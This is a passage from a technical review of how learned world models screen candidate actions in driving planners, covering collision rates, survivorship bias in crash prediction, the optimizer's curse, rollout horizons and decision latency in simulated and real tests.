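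The car was clearly better at stopping with the learned world model than with constant-velocity prediction. In merging, constant-velocity prediction marked slowing down as a rear-end danger in 36% of decisions after a stop request, compared with 9% for the world model. The car stopped after 90 of 100 requests with constant-velocity prediction and after all 100 with the world model. In replayed traffic, constant-velocity prediction marked slowing down as a danger in 69% of these decisions and the car took 3.4 seconds to stop, compared with 37% and 1.8 seconds for the world model. A car that cannot stop promptly could be dangerous in situations these tests don't include, such as when a passenger notices a hazard the system has missed.

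On a roundabout, neither version had any collisions in 150 episodes. By the rule of three, either could still have a true collision rate of up to 2%, so this result doesn't show whether their rates differ.

Better prediction could still prevent more collisions. In replayed traffic, Jev had no collisions when its predictions came from a copy of the simulator, which reproduced the other drivers' reactions exactly. Perfect prediction of those reactions would therefore have prevented all 14 collisions that occurred when it used the world model. Better prediction would help little in merging, where Jev had 10 collisions even with the copy.

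### Would the result hold in other traffic?

Constant-velocity prediction may perform worse among more realistic drivers. In the merging test, the surrounding vehicles followed fixed formulas for keeping their distance and changing lanes. In the replayed test, about 97% of the other vehicles followed their recordings at any given decision, and a formula controlled the rest.

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that test results depend on how the other vehicles are driven. It compares two planners on 30 difficult lane-change scenarios, using an overall driving score out of 100. SPDM assumes other road users will keep a constant velocity. BIBeR starts with learned predictions and repeatedly adjusts the expected plans of all road users in response to one another. When the other vehicles followed a formula, SPDM scored 84.07 and BIBeR 81.17. When a learned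 model drove them in a more human-like way, SPDM fell to 63.40 and BIBeR to 70.03. On a broader set of mostly routine scenarios with the same learned traffic, SPDM was slightly ahead, at 88.53 against 87.36.

Qu and colleagues tested Jev-AD with more aggressive simulated drivers, who kept shorter gaps, braked harder and changed lanes more readily. Its collision rate stayed between 1.8% and 3.0%. This is encouraging, but those drivers still followed the same kind of formulas, so the test doesn't show how Jev-AD would perform around drivers who react like humans.

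How a planner uses predictions can matter more than which predictor makes them. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested several predictors with two planners in 50 recorded scenes where road users had to avoid each other. One planner considered only the most probable future for each road user, while the other considered several futures and kept a backup plan for each one.

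| Predictor | Collisions, single-future planner | Collisions, planner with backups |
|---|---|---|
| Simple kinematic rules | 18% | 4% |
| Learned models | 10–16% | 2–8% |
| Perfect knowledge | 12% | 2% |

Each scene is worth 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little. But collisions fell with every predictor when the researchers switched to the planner with backups. That planner's overall driving score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 with kinematic rules and between 0.79 and 0.85 with learned models. As in Jev-AD's tests, learned prediction improved overall driving more clearly than it reduced collisions. The other road users only replayed their recordings, so a model could not score higher by predicting their reactions to the car.

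### Collisions with no safe action left

In eight of Jev-AD's 12 merging collisions, the car was trapped near the end of the ramp, and the check detected the danger too late for Jev to avoid it by choosing a safe action. The decisions that led the car there had probably looked safe at the time, because the end of the ramp or the blocked gap was still beyond the two-second rollout.

The way Jev-AD simulates braking may contribute. Each rollout applies an action once and then holds the target speed. Suppose a car on a ramp is travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from the ramp's end. A single "slower" command reduces its target speed to 15 metres per second. Over two seconds the car travels at least 30 metres, leaving at most 20, which it would cover in about 1.3 seconds at its new speed. This is below the 1.5-second limit, so slowing down gets a DANGER mark. Keeping speed leaves only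 10 metres, or half a second, and gets the same mark. The car could still stop in time if it chose "slower" several times in a row, since braking steadily at 5 metres per second squared takes 40 metres. But no rollout includes that sequence, so Jev gets no indication that it would work.

Qu and colleagues do not say whether this caused any of the eight collisions. They could check by adding a rollout in which the car keeps braking until it stops. If this rollout was safe at the last few decisions before a collision, the problem was the list of actions. If it wasn't, the car needed to yield earlier.

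### Removing only the screening

CLRE, a system without a language model, provides a cleaner test of screening. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it improves the plans of an existing camera-based driving model. CLRE generates several trajectories and rejects any that would come within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position over the next three seconds. It then selects the remaining trajectory with the best overall score for progress, comfort and distance from traffic. If it rejects them all, the car follows the centre of its route at its current speed, although a separate radar check can still slow it down.

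On 36 CARLA routes, the full system had 10 collisions. When the researchers removed only the rejection step, it had 17, and the total distance driven changed by less than 0.2%. The collision rate rose from 3.18 to 5.40 per kilometre. Unlike RIA's comparison, this one isolates the effect of screening, and there were fewer collisions with screening, as expected. But 27 collisions are too few to be sure, because a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time even if screening had no effect.

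The same experiments show why collision counts should be read alongside a measure of progress. When Hu and colleagues removed the reward for moving forward, collisions fell from 10 to 2, but the car completed 15 routes instead of 22 and its average speed dropped from 2.43 to 1.64 metres per second. The researchers warn that a stalled car may never reach the part of the route where a conflict would occur.

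On the full set of 220 routes, CLRE reduced collisions from 117 to 97 while the car drove further, so the rate fell from 8.19 to 5.62 collisions per kilometre. These results reflect the whole system, which also changes how the car plans and brakes. The routes stage difficult encounters, such as pedestrians crossing in front of the car, so the rates are far higher than in ordinary driving. The routes also give a screening method many more opportunities to prevent a collision than RIA's quiet towns did. Running RIA on them, with and without the selection step, would be a much better test of its world model.

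### What the simulations leave out

RIA and Jev-AD ran on privileged state, so their results include no perception errors. A real car might miss a pedestrian behind a parked van, and a world model cannot predict the movements of someone the sensors haven't detected. CLRE's results include some of these errors because its driving model works from simulated camera images, but those images are cleaner than real ones taken in rain or low sun.

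Sun et al. and Qu et al. also ran all their tests in simulators, so their controllers never had to handle worn tyres, delayed brakes or a driver who behaves unlike anyone in the training data.

The simulated traffic also waited for each decision, so slow decisions carried no penalty in these tests. This probably affects Jev-AD's results least, since it takes about 0.25 seconds per decision and has half a second available. GPT-6-luna had the lowest collision rate in the merging test, but it needed 2.2 seconds per decision. A car moving at 20 metres per second would cover 44 metres in that time.

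## When does the world model call a dangerous action safe?

A miss occurs when the world model predicts that a dangerous action will be safe, and the system may then execute that action. This is worse than a false alarm, which makes the car reject a safe action and usually causes only a delay. Qu and colleagues report that in replayed motorway traffic, Jev-AD's world model missed 7.9% of the dangerous actions in the situations its car reached, and constant-velocity prediction missed 8.5%. Sun and colleagues report only average errors for RIA, so its miss rate is unknown.

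Some misses are ordinary inaccuracy, but others have systematic causes: training data without crashes, predictions that barely change with the action, the selection step, and scenes unlike anything in the training data.

### Training data that almost always end safely

Crashes are rare in recorded driving, so the recordings are misleading about what follows a dangerous moment. In a typical recording, a van pulls out, the driver brakes, and everyone drives on. A model trained on thousands of these recordings learns to predict a safe ending when a van pulls out. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* calls this survivorship bias because the data contain almost only encounters that ended well.

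The researchers tested the world models on 100 dashcam videos of real accidents involving the filming car. They started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before each collision. Each model received one camera image and the path the car actually drove, but no information about how other road users would move. The researchers then judged whether each generated video showed a collision, without seeing which model had produced it.

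Starting from half a second before impact, Vista, the video model that ImagiDrive uses, generated a collision in 9% of the scenes. GEM, another driving video model, did so in 12%. The researchers' "neutral world model", trained partly on accident videos, did so in 86%. Uncertainty about the future can't explain the low figures, because little can change in half a second. Full braking at 8 metres per second squared, for example, shortens the distance travelled by only 1 metre.

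Vista and GEM most often avoided the crash by changing the filming car's path, for example by slowing or stopping it. In other videos, the gap stopped closing because the other vehicle moved at the same speed or the whole scene froze. These two patterns accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In the remaining crash-free videos, another road user changed course or speed, or faded from view. In one side collision, Vista made the crossing van vanish and GEM stopped the filming car.

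The most common pattern is especially harmful for screening. If the system uses the world model to simulate the car continuing, but the video shows the car stopping, the score applies to an action that was not on the list of candidate actions.

The researchers trained the neutral model on routine driving from nuScenes and on 6,194 crash clips. After they repeated some clips to balance the manoeuvres, crashes made up 41% of the training samples. They also gave extra weight to the parts of the image containing other road users, because these areas are small and would otherwise have little influence on training compared with the background.

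The comparison somewhat favours the neutral model, which was trained on other videos from the same accident collection. But that training did not make it predict a crash for every dashcam clip. On 50 collision-free clips from that collection, it generated a collision in 8%, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model generated a collision in more than 1%.

The 8% is only four clips, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Even a 1% rate would be a nuisance, because a system that checked one action twice a second would predict a false collision every 50 seconds on average.

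### Do better predictions lead to better choices?

The researchers next used the generated futures to choose between two trajectories in each of 200 NAVSIM scenes. Each trajectory came from a different driving model, and the researchers picked scenes where one scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. The chosen trajectories had an average score of 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the neutral model. Always choosing the better trajectory would have given 0.959.

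These averages imply that Vista led to the right choice in roughly 58% to 66% of the scenes and the neutral model in roughly 77% to 82%, compared with 50% for a random choice. The neutral model was better but still led to the wrong choice in about one scene in five. The gain would be much smaller in ordinary driving, where both trajectories are usually acceptable.

The researchers also tested both world models, without further training, on images recorded from a real vehicle. In six trials in Wisconsin, a person drove an electric Ford van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, which someone pulled across the van's path. The conditions included snow, and in some trials the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle. The models were run after the trials and never controlled the van.

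The researchers selected ten moments from each trial, five before the dummy began to cross and five while the driver was responding. At each moment, they used the models' predictions to choose between continuing and braking, and counted the choice as correct if it matched the driver's action.

| Stage | Correct action | Vista | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | continue | 100% | 90% |
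| During the crossing | brake | 30% | 100% |

The neutral model's three errors were all early braking, at the last selected moment before the dummy moved. Vista's errors were all decisions to keep driving towards the dummy. In one example, continuing scored 0.75 and braking 0.59 with Vista's futures, compared with 0.06 and 0.98 with the neutral model's. In Vista's futures, the dummy stayed at about the same distance while the van moved forward.

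A missed hazard affects the scoring formula used here in two ways. It removes the safety penalty, and it changes the progress term, which rewards slowing down only if the world model predicts a conflict. If the model misses a pedestrian, the formula therefore rewards driving on.

The contrast between the two models is large, but the 60 moments come from only six trials with similar crossings. The van was moving at only about 2 to 4 metres per second, slow enough to stop within 2 metres under firm braking. In faster traffic, the model would have to detect the danger from much further away.

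### Would RIA's world model make the same mistake?

RIA's model probably misses collisions less often than Vista, because it predicts changes in position and speed and adds them to the present state. To miss a collision half a second away, it would have to predict a large, sudden change in someone's motion. Constant-velocity prediction, which can't learn a bias towards safe endings because it isn't trained on data, detected 95% of collisions in Qu and colleagues' tests.

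RIA's training data also include near-failures. Jev-AD's data contain mistakes too, and its world model detected more than 90% of collisions in both simulated and replayed traffic.

A milder form of the bias could remain in how RIA's model predicts other drivers' reactions. If Traffic Manager drives the other vehicles in the training data, they will usually brake when a car pulls in front of them, and the model will learn to expect this. Suppose it predicts that the driver behind will brake at 4 metres per second squared, but the driver doesn't react. After one second, the real gap would be 2 metres smaller than predicted, so a critical gap of 2 metres would appear as a comfortable 4 metres.

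Sun and colleagues report no test for this. They could run one by starting rollouts shortly before recorded collisions and counting how many contain the collision.

### Predictions that barely depend on the action

Vista and GEM often failed to follow the path they received as input. A world model with this fault can still predict recorded driving accurately by ignoring the action and continuing the car's past motion, because recent motion largely determines what a car does in the next half second. For example, a car that has been turning left is usually still turning left a moment later.

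In screening, all candidates share the same past and differ only in the action. A world model whose predictions don't depend on the action produces the same rollout for "move left" and "stay in lane". If staying in lane is safe, the lane change will look equally safe.

In *Does the Action Matter?*, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026) measured how strongly predictions depend on the action. They trained small networks to predict images in which every pixel has a label, such as road, car or person. The networks received four past images, the car's past speeds and turning rates, and the action, which was the car's speed and turning rate over the coming interval. After training, the researchers kept the past the same but replaced the action with a wrong one. If a network ignores the action, its predictions shouldn't get worse.

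The experiments used recorded driving from Cityscapes and BDD100K, predicting 0.54 seconds ahead for Cityscapes and 0.6 seconds for BDD100K. The score measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap, averaged over the classes, with 100 for a perfect match. One version of the network received the action only with the input images, while the other used it to adjust the network's internal features at every stage.

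| Data | Where the action enters | Gain from the true action over no action | Loss with another drive's action | Loss with turning set to zero | Loss with "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | input only | 2.1 | 14.8 | 7.1 | 11.9 |
| Cityscapes | every stage | 2.5 | 23.2 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| BDD100K | input only | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| BDD100K | every stage | 0.6 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 4.9 |

The networks used the action. When given an action from another drive, every version did worse than a network with no action input. But this was hard to see from their accuracy on recorded driving, which the true action raised by at most 2.5 points. The two versions were also almost equally accurate, although one depended on the action about 1.6 times as strongly as the other.

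The researchers checked their method in an artificial environment where the future action differed from the past one in 70% of cases. In this environment, the true action raised the score from 60 to 88. They also trained one network on scrambled actions so that it had to learn to ignore them. Replacing that network's actions changed its score by at most 0.02 points, which confirms that the test can identify a network that ignores the actions it is given.

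A large loss shows that the prediction depends on the action, but the prediction may still change in the wrong way when the action changes. Some replacement actions were implausible, such as a high speed immediately after a standstill, and this probably accounts for part of the loss. The networks had only about 13 million parameters, so larger world models may behave differently.

The test also provides little evidence about other drivers' reactions, which matter most for a lane change. On both datasets, the true action improved predictions most for poles, traffic lights and traffic signs. These objects don't move, so the network was mainly using the action to predict how the camera's view would shift.

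BDD100K is also a weak test of steering because the car was driving almost straight in 90% of the samples, so setting the turning rate to zero changed very little. A world model trained mostly on such data would have few examples of how a lane change affects surrounding traffic.

Sun and colleagues recognise the problem. They write that RIA's world model must be consistently sensitive to the action, and that its design keeps the rollouts for different sub-actions distinguishable. The random actions in the training data should help, because they make the next action harder to guess from the past. But the researchers report no test of whether it worked.

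A basic test would compare rollouts for braking and for constant speed from the same starting state. If the real car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the two predicted positions should be 2.5 metres apart after one second. A difference of only half a metre would mean that braking has far too little effect on the model's predictions. A harder and more useful test would compare the predicted reaction of the car behind with its reaction in the simulator, for both a lane change and staying in lane.

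### Choosing the best-looking candidate favours errors

Choosing the action with the best predicted outcome can produce misses even when the predictions have no bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so choosing the top one tends to select overestimates.

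In the simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average but gets zero.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. When they are one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, it averages 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than that paper reported.

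RIA's three versions of a lane change are close to the worst case because they are almost equally dangerous, so small errors can change which one is chosen.

The same effect weakens a check that only labels actions safe or dangerous. Suppose three candidates are all dangerous and the world model misses each one 7.3% of the time, which was Jev-AD's miss rate on held-out replayed traffic. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one candidate looks safe is

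$$1 - (1 - 0.073)^3 \approx 0.20$$

A system that picks any safe-looking candidate would therefore execute a dangerous action in about 20% of these situations, even though each prediction is right 93% of the time. The figure rises to about 32% with five dangerous candidates and 91% with 32 dangerous candidates.

Real misses are rarely independent, because the candidates share the same scene and the same nearby vehicles. If the model places the car behind too far back, it will probably misjudge all three lane changes. When the errors are perfectly correlated, the model misses all three or none, and the probability of missing at least one falls to 7.3%. For similar candidates, the true figure probably lies between 7.3% and 20%.

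Correlated misses are less frequent but harder to notice. When errors are independent, a miss usually makes only one of the three dangerous candidates look safe, and the warnings on the other two show that the situation is risky. If errors are perfectly correlated, all three look safe at once, so RIA's rule for braking when every candidate breaches a critical limit would not trigger.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate to account for what was already likely beforehand. For example, Jev-AD has a 7.3% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate in replayed traffic. At those rates, if 5% of the actions in a certain kind of scene are dangerous, an action labelled safe is actually dangerous about 0.4% of the time. If 80% are dangerous, the figure is about 24%. The system should therefore give less weight to a single "safe" label when traffic is dense or when it has marked every other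 action as dangerous. RIA and Jev-AD don't make this adjustment, although Jev-AD also makes its check more cautious by subtracting an extra second from each time to collision in replayed traffic.

### When do more candidates help?

*Search or Scoring?* (2026) treats a candidate's predicted cost as its real cost plus an error. Since shared errors cancel, only the part that varies between candidates matters. If $\sigma$ is the size of that part and $N$ the number of candidates, the chosen candidate's real cost exceeds the lowest available real cost by at most

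$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

on average. If $\sigma$ is small compared with the real differences between candidates, a failure means that no good candidate was on the list, and adding candidates can help. If $\sigma$ is large, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost is mostly the one the model overrates most. Adding more candidates then mainly lowers the predicted cost without making the choice safer.

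This is another reason to give RIA a braking candidate. Adding ten more kinds of acceleration would mostly raise the chance that an error determines the ranking.

Networks trained to score candidates can make the problem worse. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied scorers learned from preferences in simulated robot tasks. On a drawer task, one scorer was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its ranking of the planner's 256 proposals correlated at only 0.07 with the true ranking. In another task, a scorer with a correlation of 0.08 on the labelled data reached 0.66 on the planner's proposals. Developers therefore need to test a scorer on the candidates it will have to compare.

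More powerful search does not always exploit the model's errors more. In simulated navigation tasks, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner overestimated its results by nearly the same amount. A planner that used the model's gradients to improve its plans showed no sign of exploiting errors more than one that sampled plans at random. Much of the overestimation probably arose because the researchers had trained the value estimate in a way that favoured high outcomes.

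*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as the model ranking one option above another when the reverse is true. This definition suits screening, which depends on how the candidate actions are ranked. As a safeguard, *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) flags any action whose predicted score is within twice the model's error of the best score, because the model cannot reliably rank the two actions.

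This rule would flag any candidates less than 1.7 metres apart if applied to RIA's positions, using the average final error of 0.85 metres as a rough guide. The three versions of "maintain speed" end at most 0.56 metres apart, so the rule would always flag them. RIA could then choose the most cautious version, or compare them with braking, instead of relying on a ranking that may be noise. The rule is cautious because it makes no allowance for errors that all three share.

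### Unfamiliar scenes without a warning

A world model produces a prediction for any input, even one unlike its training data. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that Jev-AD's model gives no estimate of its uncertainty and cannot detect unfamiliar inputs. Sun and colleagues report no uncertainty estimate for RIA either.

In the test with more aggressive simulated drivers, Jev-AD's world model still detected 95% of dangerous actions, and false alarms rose only to 3.8%. However, that traffic differed only moderately from its training traffic. Qu and colleagues trained separate models for simulated and recorded traffic and did not test either model on the other's data.

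In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a small simulated car that had to avoid two zones, but the data never showed it entering one of them. When they used the model to predict a path into that zone, the model predicted that the car would jump out of it to a safe place. As with the van that vanished in Vista's prediction, the model replaced an outcome missing from its data with a safe one.

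Their system, UNISafe, is a latent safety filter, which uses a world model's internal state to judge whether a robot's next action could lead to an unavoidable failure. If so, the filter replaces the action with a safer one. UNISafe adds a measure of unfamiliarity. Several networks, trained on the same data from different starting values, each predict the next internal state. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where data are missing. The measure is

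$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ measures how spread out a prediction is. The first term is the spread of all the predictions pooled together, and the second is the average spread within each one. Suppose every network predicts an even chance that a driver will brake. Both terms are large, but they cancel, because the networks agree about how unpredictable the driver is. If half of them confidently predict braking and the other half acceleration, $u$ is large.

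The researchers set the alarm threshold using familiar data kept out of training, so that familiar situations would rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar situations the filter misses. The filter treats any predicted step above the threshold as a failure, like a crash, and learns to steer away before reaching it.

UNISafe correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones with the small car, after training on data that contained no failures. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it classified correctly to 43%.

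A different kind of detector recognised 87% of unsafe states when given the current state together with the action, but only 56% when given states alone. The model's false predictions resemble familiar states, so a check on the predicted outcome can easily accept them.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

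| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Same filter using total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with no filter and cut it by a third compared with the plain filter. The version in the last row also reacted to ordinary randomness, so it failed slightly less but often didn't finish the task. With a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the plain filter.

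This method would be harder to use in a car. UNISafe overrode more than a third of the robot arm's actions, and a car that braked that often would be useless and possibly dangerous. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and can stay near such states. But a car can come round a bend and meet an overturned lorry lying across both lanes. The scene is then unfamiliar whatever the car does, and the world model's prediction for braking may be as unreliable as its predictions for other actions.

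Measuring disagreement between networks may also fail to reveal survivorship bias. If every network has learned from the same recordings that a van pulling out ends safely, they may all make the same wrong prediction with high confidence. Seo and colleagues warn that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations. Accident data and uncertainty estimates therefore address different errors, and a screening system would probably need both.

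RIA's world model predicts a short list of numbers, so training several copies should be feasible. The system could run each candidate through every copy and score it by its worst rollout. This would reduce the optimiser's curse, because the system would no longer choose a candidate that looked safe in only one copy.

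## How far ahead must the check look, and how fast must it run?

A rollout that ends too soon can show the car driving safely towards something it can no longer avoid. The necessary length depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the time the system takes to decide. For a stationary obstacle, a short calculation gives this length.

### Stopping for a stationary obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at a constant speed $v$ towards a broken-down lorry. In a rollout of $H$ seconds, the car covers $vH$ metres. If the system treats any predicted distance below $d$ as critical, it first flags the lorry when the gap is

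$$vH + d$$

The real car keeps going for a delay of $L$ seconds while the system computes and the brakes respond. It then brakes at a rate $a$. To stop, it needs

$$vL + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The flag comes in time if the flagging distance is at least as long as the stopping distance. That holds up to a speed of

$$v_{\max} = a(H-L) + \sqrt{a^2(H-L)^2 + 2ad}$$

The table uses RIA's critical distance of 3 metres and braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

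| Horizon | Delay | Highest speed at which the flag comes in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | none | 60 km/h |
| 1 s | 0.5 s | 39 km/h |
| 1 s | 1 s | 23 km/h |
| 2 s | none | 106 km/h |
| 2 s | 0.5 s | 82 km/h |

The formula uses horizon and delay only through their difference, $H - L$, so adding half a second of computing time has the same effect as cutting half a second off the rollout.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes a straight road, a world model that knows about the lorry and predicts the distance correctly, and brakes that reach full force at once. It also allows the car to stop with its bumper touching the lorry. To stop with 3 metres to spare, a car with a 1-second horizon and no delay could go no faster than 50 km/h. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the 60 km/h in the first row falls to 37 km/h.

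These speeds are limits for the rollout alone, and other parts of RIA may brake earlier. Its hard rule for imminent collisions has no published threshold. Its controller adds 3 risk points when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, which happens at a gap of $1.5v$. Above 6 metres per second, that gap is longer than $v + 3$, so the controller responds to the lorry before the 1-second rollout does. But the added points lower the speed setting by only about 15%, so something else must stop the car. Traffic Manager's own check for vehicles ahead would often do that.

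The same formula gives the horizon a car needs at a given speed:

$$H = L + \frac{v}{2a} - \frac{d}{v}$$

With a delay of half a second, this is 1.3 seconds at 50 km/h, 2.4 seconds at 100 km/h and 3.0 seconds at 130 km/h. A fixed 1-second horizon may therefore suit slow town streets but is too short for a motorway. Another way to deal with high speeds would be to check that the car could still stop from where the rollout ends.

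Jev-AD looks further ahead than its 2-second rollout because it also measures the time to collision during the rollout. A car travelling at a constant speed $v$ gets a DANGER mark if the rollout ends less than 1.5 seconds from a stationary obstacle, so the mark appears once the gap falls below $3.5v$. If the obstacle comes within that gap just after a decision, the system waits up to 0.5 seconds for the next decision and takes another 0.25 seconds to compute it. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car can then stop before the obstacle from speeds up to 99 km/h. Above about 103 km/h, the world model's range becomes the limit, because it lists only vehicles within 100 metres and the car covers more than that in 3.5 seconds.

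An early warning helps only if the system then brakes for long enough. None of Jev-AD's rollouts shows the car braking several times in a row, which it may need to do near the end of a ramp.

### What a longer rollout costs

Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so an early error affects everything after it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives a rough bound on how fast the error can grow:

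$$\text{error after } n \text{ steps} \approx \frac{\varepsilon K^n}{K-1}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest one-step error, and $K$, which must be above 1, is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two states. If $K$ is 1.1, going from 10 steps to 20 makes the bound 2.6 times as large. Real errors can grow much more slowly than the bound allows.

*Dreamer-SAC* (2026) gave a driving world model the same actions the car had taken and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones. The average error rose from 0.855 at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth. These are errors in reward, so they don't directly measure how far off the predictions were in metres.

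Errors in predicted positions often come from another driver's braking. If the world model misjudges the braking by 1 metre per second squared, the predicted position is wrong by half a metre after one second, 2 metres after two and 8 metres after four. An 8-metre error is as large as the distance at which RIA stops penalising a candidate.

Restarting from fresh measurements keeps these errors from building up over a whole drive. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this among several methods that reduce the problem without removing it. RIA and Jev-AD both restart at every decision, so their errors grow only within a single rollout.

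A longer rollout also takes longer to compute. In *The DAWN of World-Action Interactive Models*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how rollout length affects both driving score and computing time. Their system, DAWN, proposes a four-second trajectory, predicts latent features of the scene that would follow, and uses the prediction to revise the trajectory, repeating this for several rounds. The researchers kept the trajectory at four seconds and varied only how far ahead the world model predicted. Scores are on NAVSIM, out of 100.

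| Rollout | Score | Score without the revision rounds | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.8 | 82.8 | 331 ms |
| 1 s | 84.7 | 83.9 | 503 ms |
| 2 s | 87.3 | 84.3 | 691 ms |
| 3 s | 87.5 | 84.6 | 850 ms |
| 4 s | 87.9 | 85.2 | 1,068 ms |

The first two seconds of rollout brought 4.5 of the 5.1 points gained. Extending the rollout to four seconds added 0.6 points and took 377 milliseconds longer. Most of the benefit also depended on the revision rounds. A four-second rollout without revision scored lower than a two-second rollout with it.

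Whether those last 377 milliseconds are worthwhile depends on the hazard. For the broken-down lorry they are, because they extend the horizon by two seconds, so $H - L$ grows by 1.6 seconds. For a child who was hidden between parked cars, a longer horizon gives no earlier warning, and the delay adds 5 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h. NAVSIM doesn't penalise slow plans, so its scores can't be used to judge whether the longer horizon justifies the delay. DAWN revises a single trajectory rather than ranking candidate actions, so the best horizon for a screening system may differ.

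### Choosing the length scene by scene

A system can also decide during the rollout whether to continue. *RISE* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same team, adds a small network that makes this choice after each predicted second. On NAVSIM, the rollout can stop anywhere between zero and four seconds.

To train the network, the researchers ran the planner at every possible length and recorded its score. Let $q_h$ be the planning score after $h$ steps. Continuing is the correct answer if, for some longer length $j$,

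$$(q_j - q_h) - \lambda(j - h) > 0$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of one more step, set at 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. While driving, the network can't know these scores, so it estimates the gain from the features predicted so far.

| When the rollout stops | Average steps | Time | Score on NAVSIM's extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a random length | 2.03 | 264 ms | 89.5 |
| When the predicted features stop changing | 2.98 | 309 ms | 89.7 |
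| When the network predicts too little gain | 2.40 | 287 ms | 90.8 |

The researchers also ran every scene at each fixed length and grouped the scenes by the length that scored best. A four-second rollout lowered the score from 89.9 to 88.4 in the 1,248 scenes where skipping the rollout was best, and raised it from 88.5 to 91.1 in the 2,180 scenes where four seconds was best. These differences are probably exaggerated, because the researchers formed the groups after seeing the scores. Even if the scores varied only at random, each group would still score best at its own length. The comparison with random stopping is better evidence that the network chooses well.

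In a safety check, the network could stop the rollout just before it reaches the hazard. Its examples of scenes that need no rollout are open roads with little traffic, where cars often travel fastest and need to look furthest ahead. Its inputs also don't include the car's speed as a separate number. A screening system could use the stopping formula to set a minimum rollout length for the current speed, and let a network like this one decide only whether to extend it.

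### How long decisions take

Jev-AD takes 0.25 seconds per decision, split about equally between the world model and Jev. In *Steins; Gate Drive*, Qiu and Schotten (2026) timed five language models that chose directly among the same kind of highway-env actions, without rollouts. The table also shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h during each decision.

| Decision maker | Time per decision | Distance at 50 km/h |
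|---|---|---|
| Jev-AD | 0.25 s | 3.5 m |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 s | 3.9 m |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.97 s | 13 m |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.86 s | 26 m |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.05 s | 28 m |
| GPT-6-luna with Jev-AD's world model | 2.2 s | 31 m |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 20.3 s | 282 m |

A quick answer is of little use if it leads to poor driving. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the five models, averaged only 9.5 km/h on a simulated motorway.

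GPT-6-luna had the fewest collisions in Qu and colleagues' merging test, but on a real road its delay could cancel the benefit of the predictions. If each decision starts only when the last one ends, the system takes 4.4 seconds to respond to an obstacle that appears just after a decision begins, because it must finish that decision and then make another. Jev-AD's check looks only 3.5 seconds ahead, so the system could not guarantee a timely response to a stationary obstacle at any speed.

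Sun and colleagues do not report how long RIA takes. It has to get a reply from DeepSeek V3.2 over the internet and then run three or four rollouts. The response time of DeepSeek-v4-flash can't be used for V3.2, because they are different models and response time depends heavily on how much reasoning a model writes out.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) is a rare test in which a real car kept moving during the delay before each new command. General-purpose models received camera images and sent commands for steering, speed and duration to drive a Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park. Target speeds reached 3.5 metres per second, and a safety driver kept a foot over the brake. The median time from the previous exchange with the car to a new driving command was 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.5 for Grok 4.6 and 22.2 for Claude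 Fable 5.1. These times include delays from the agent software around each model.

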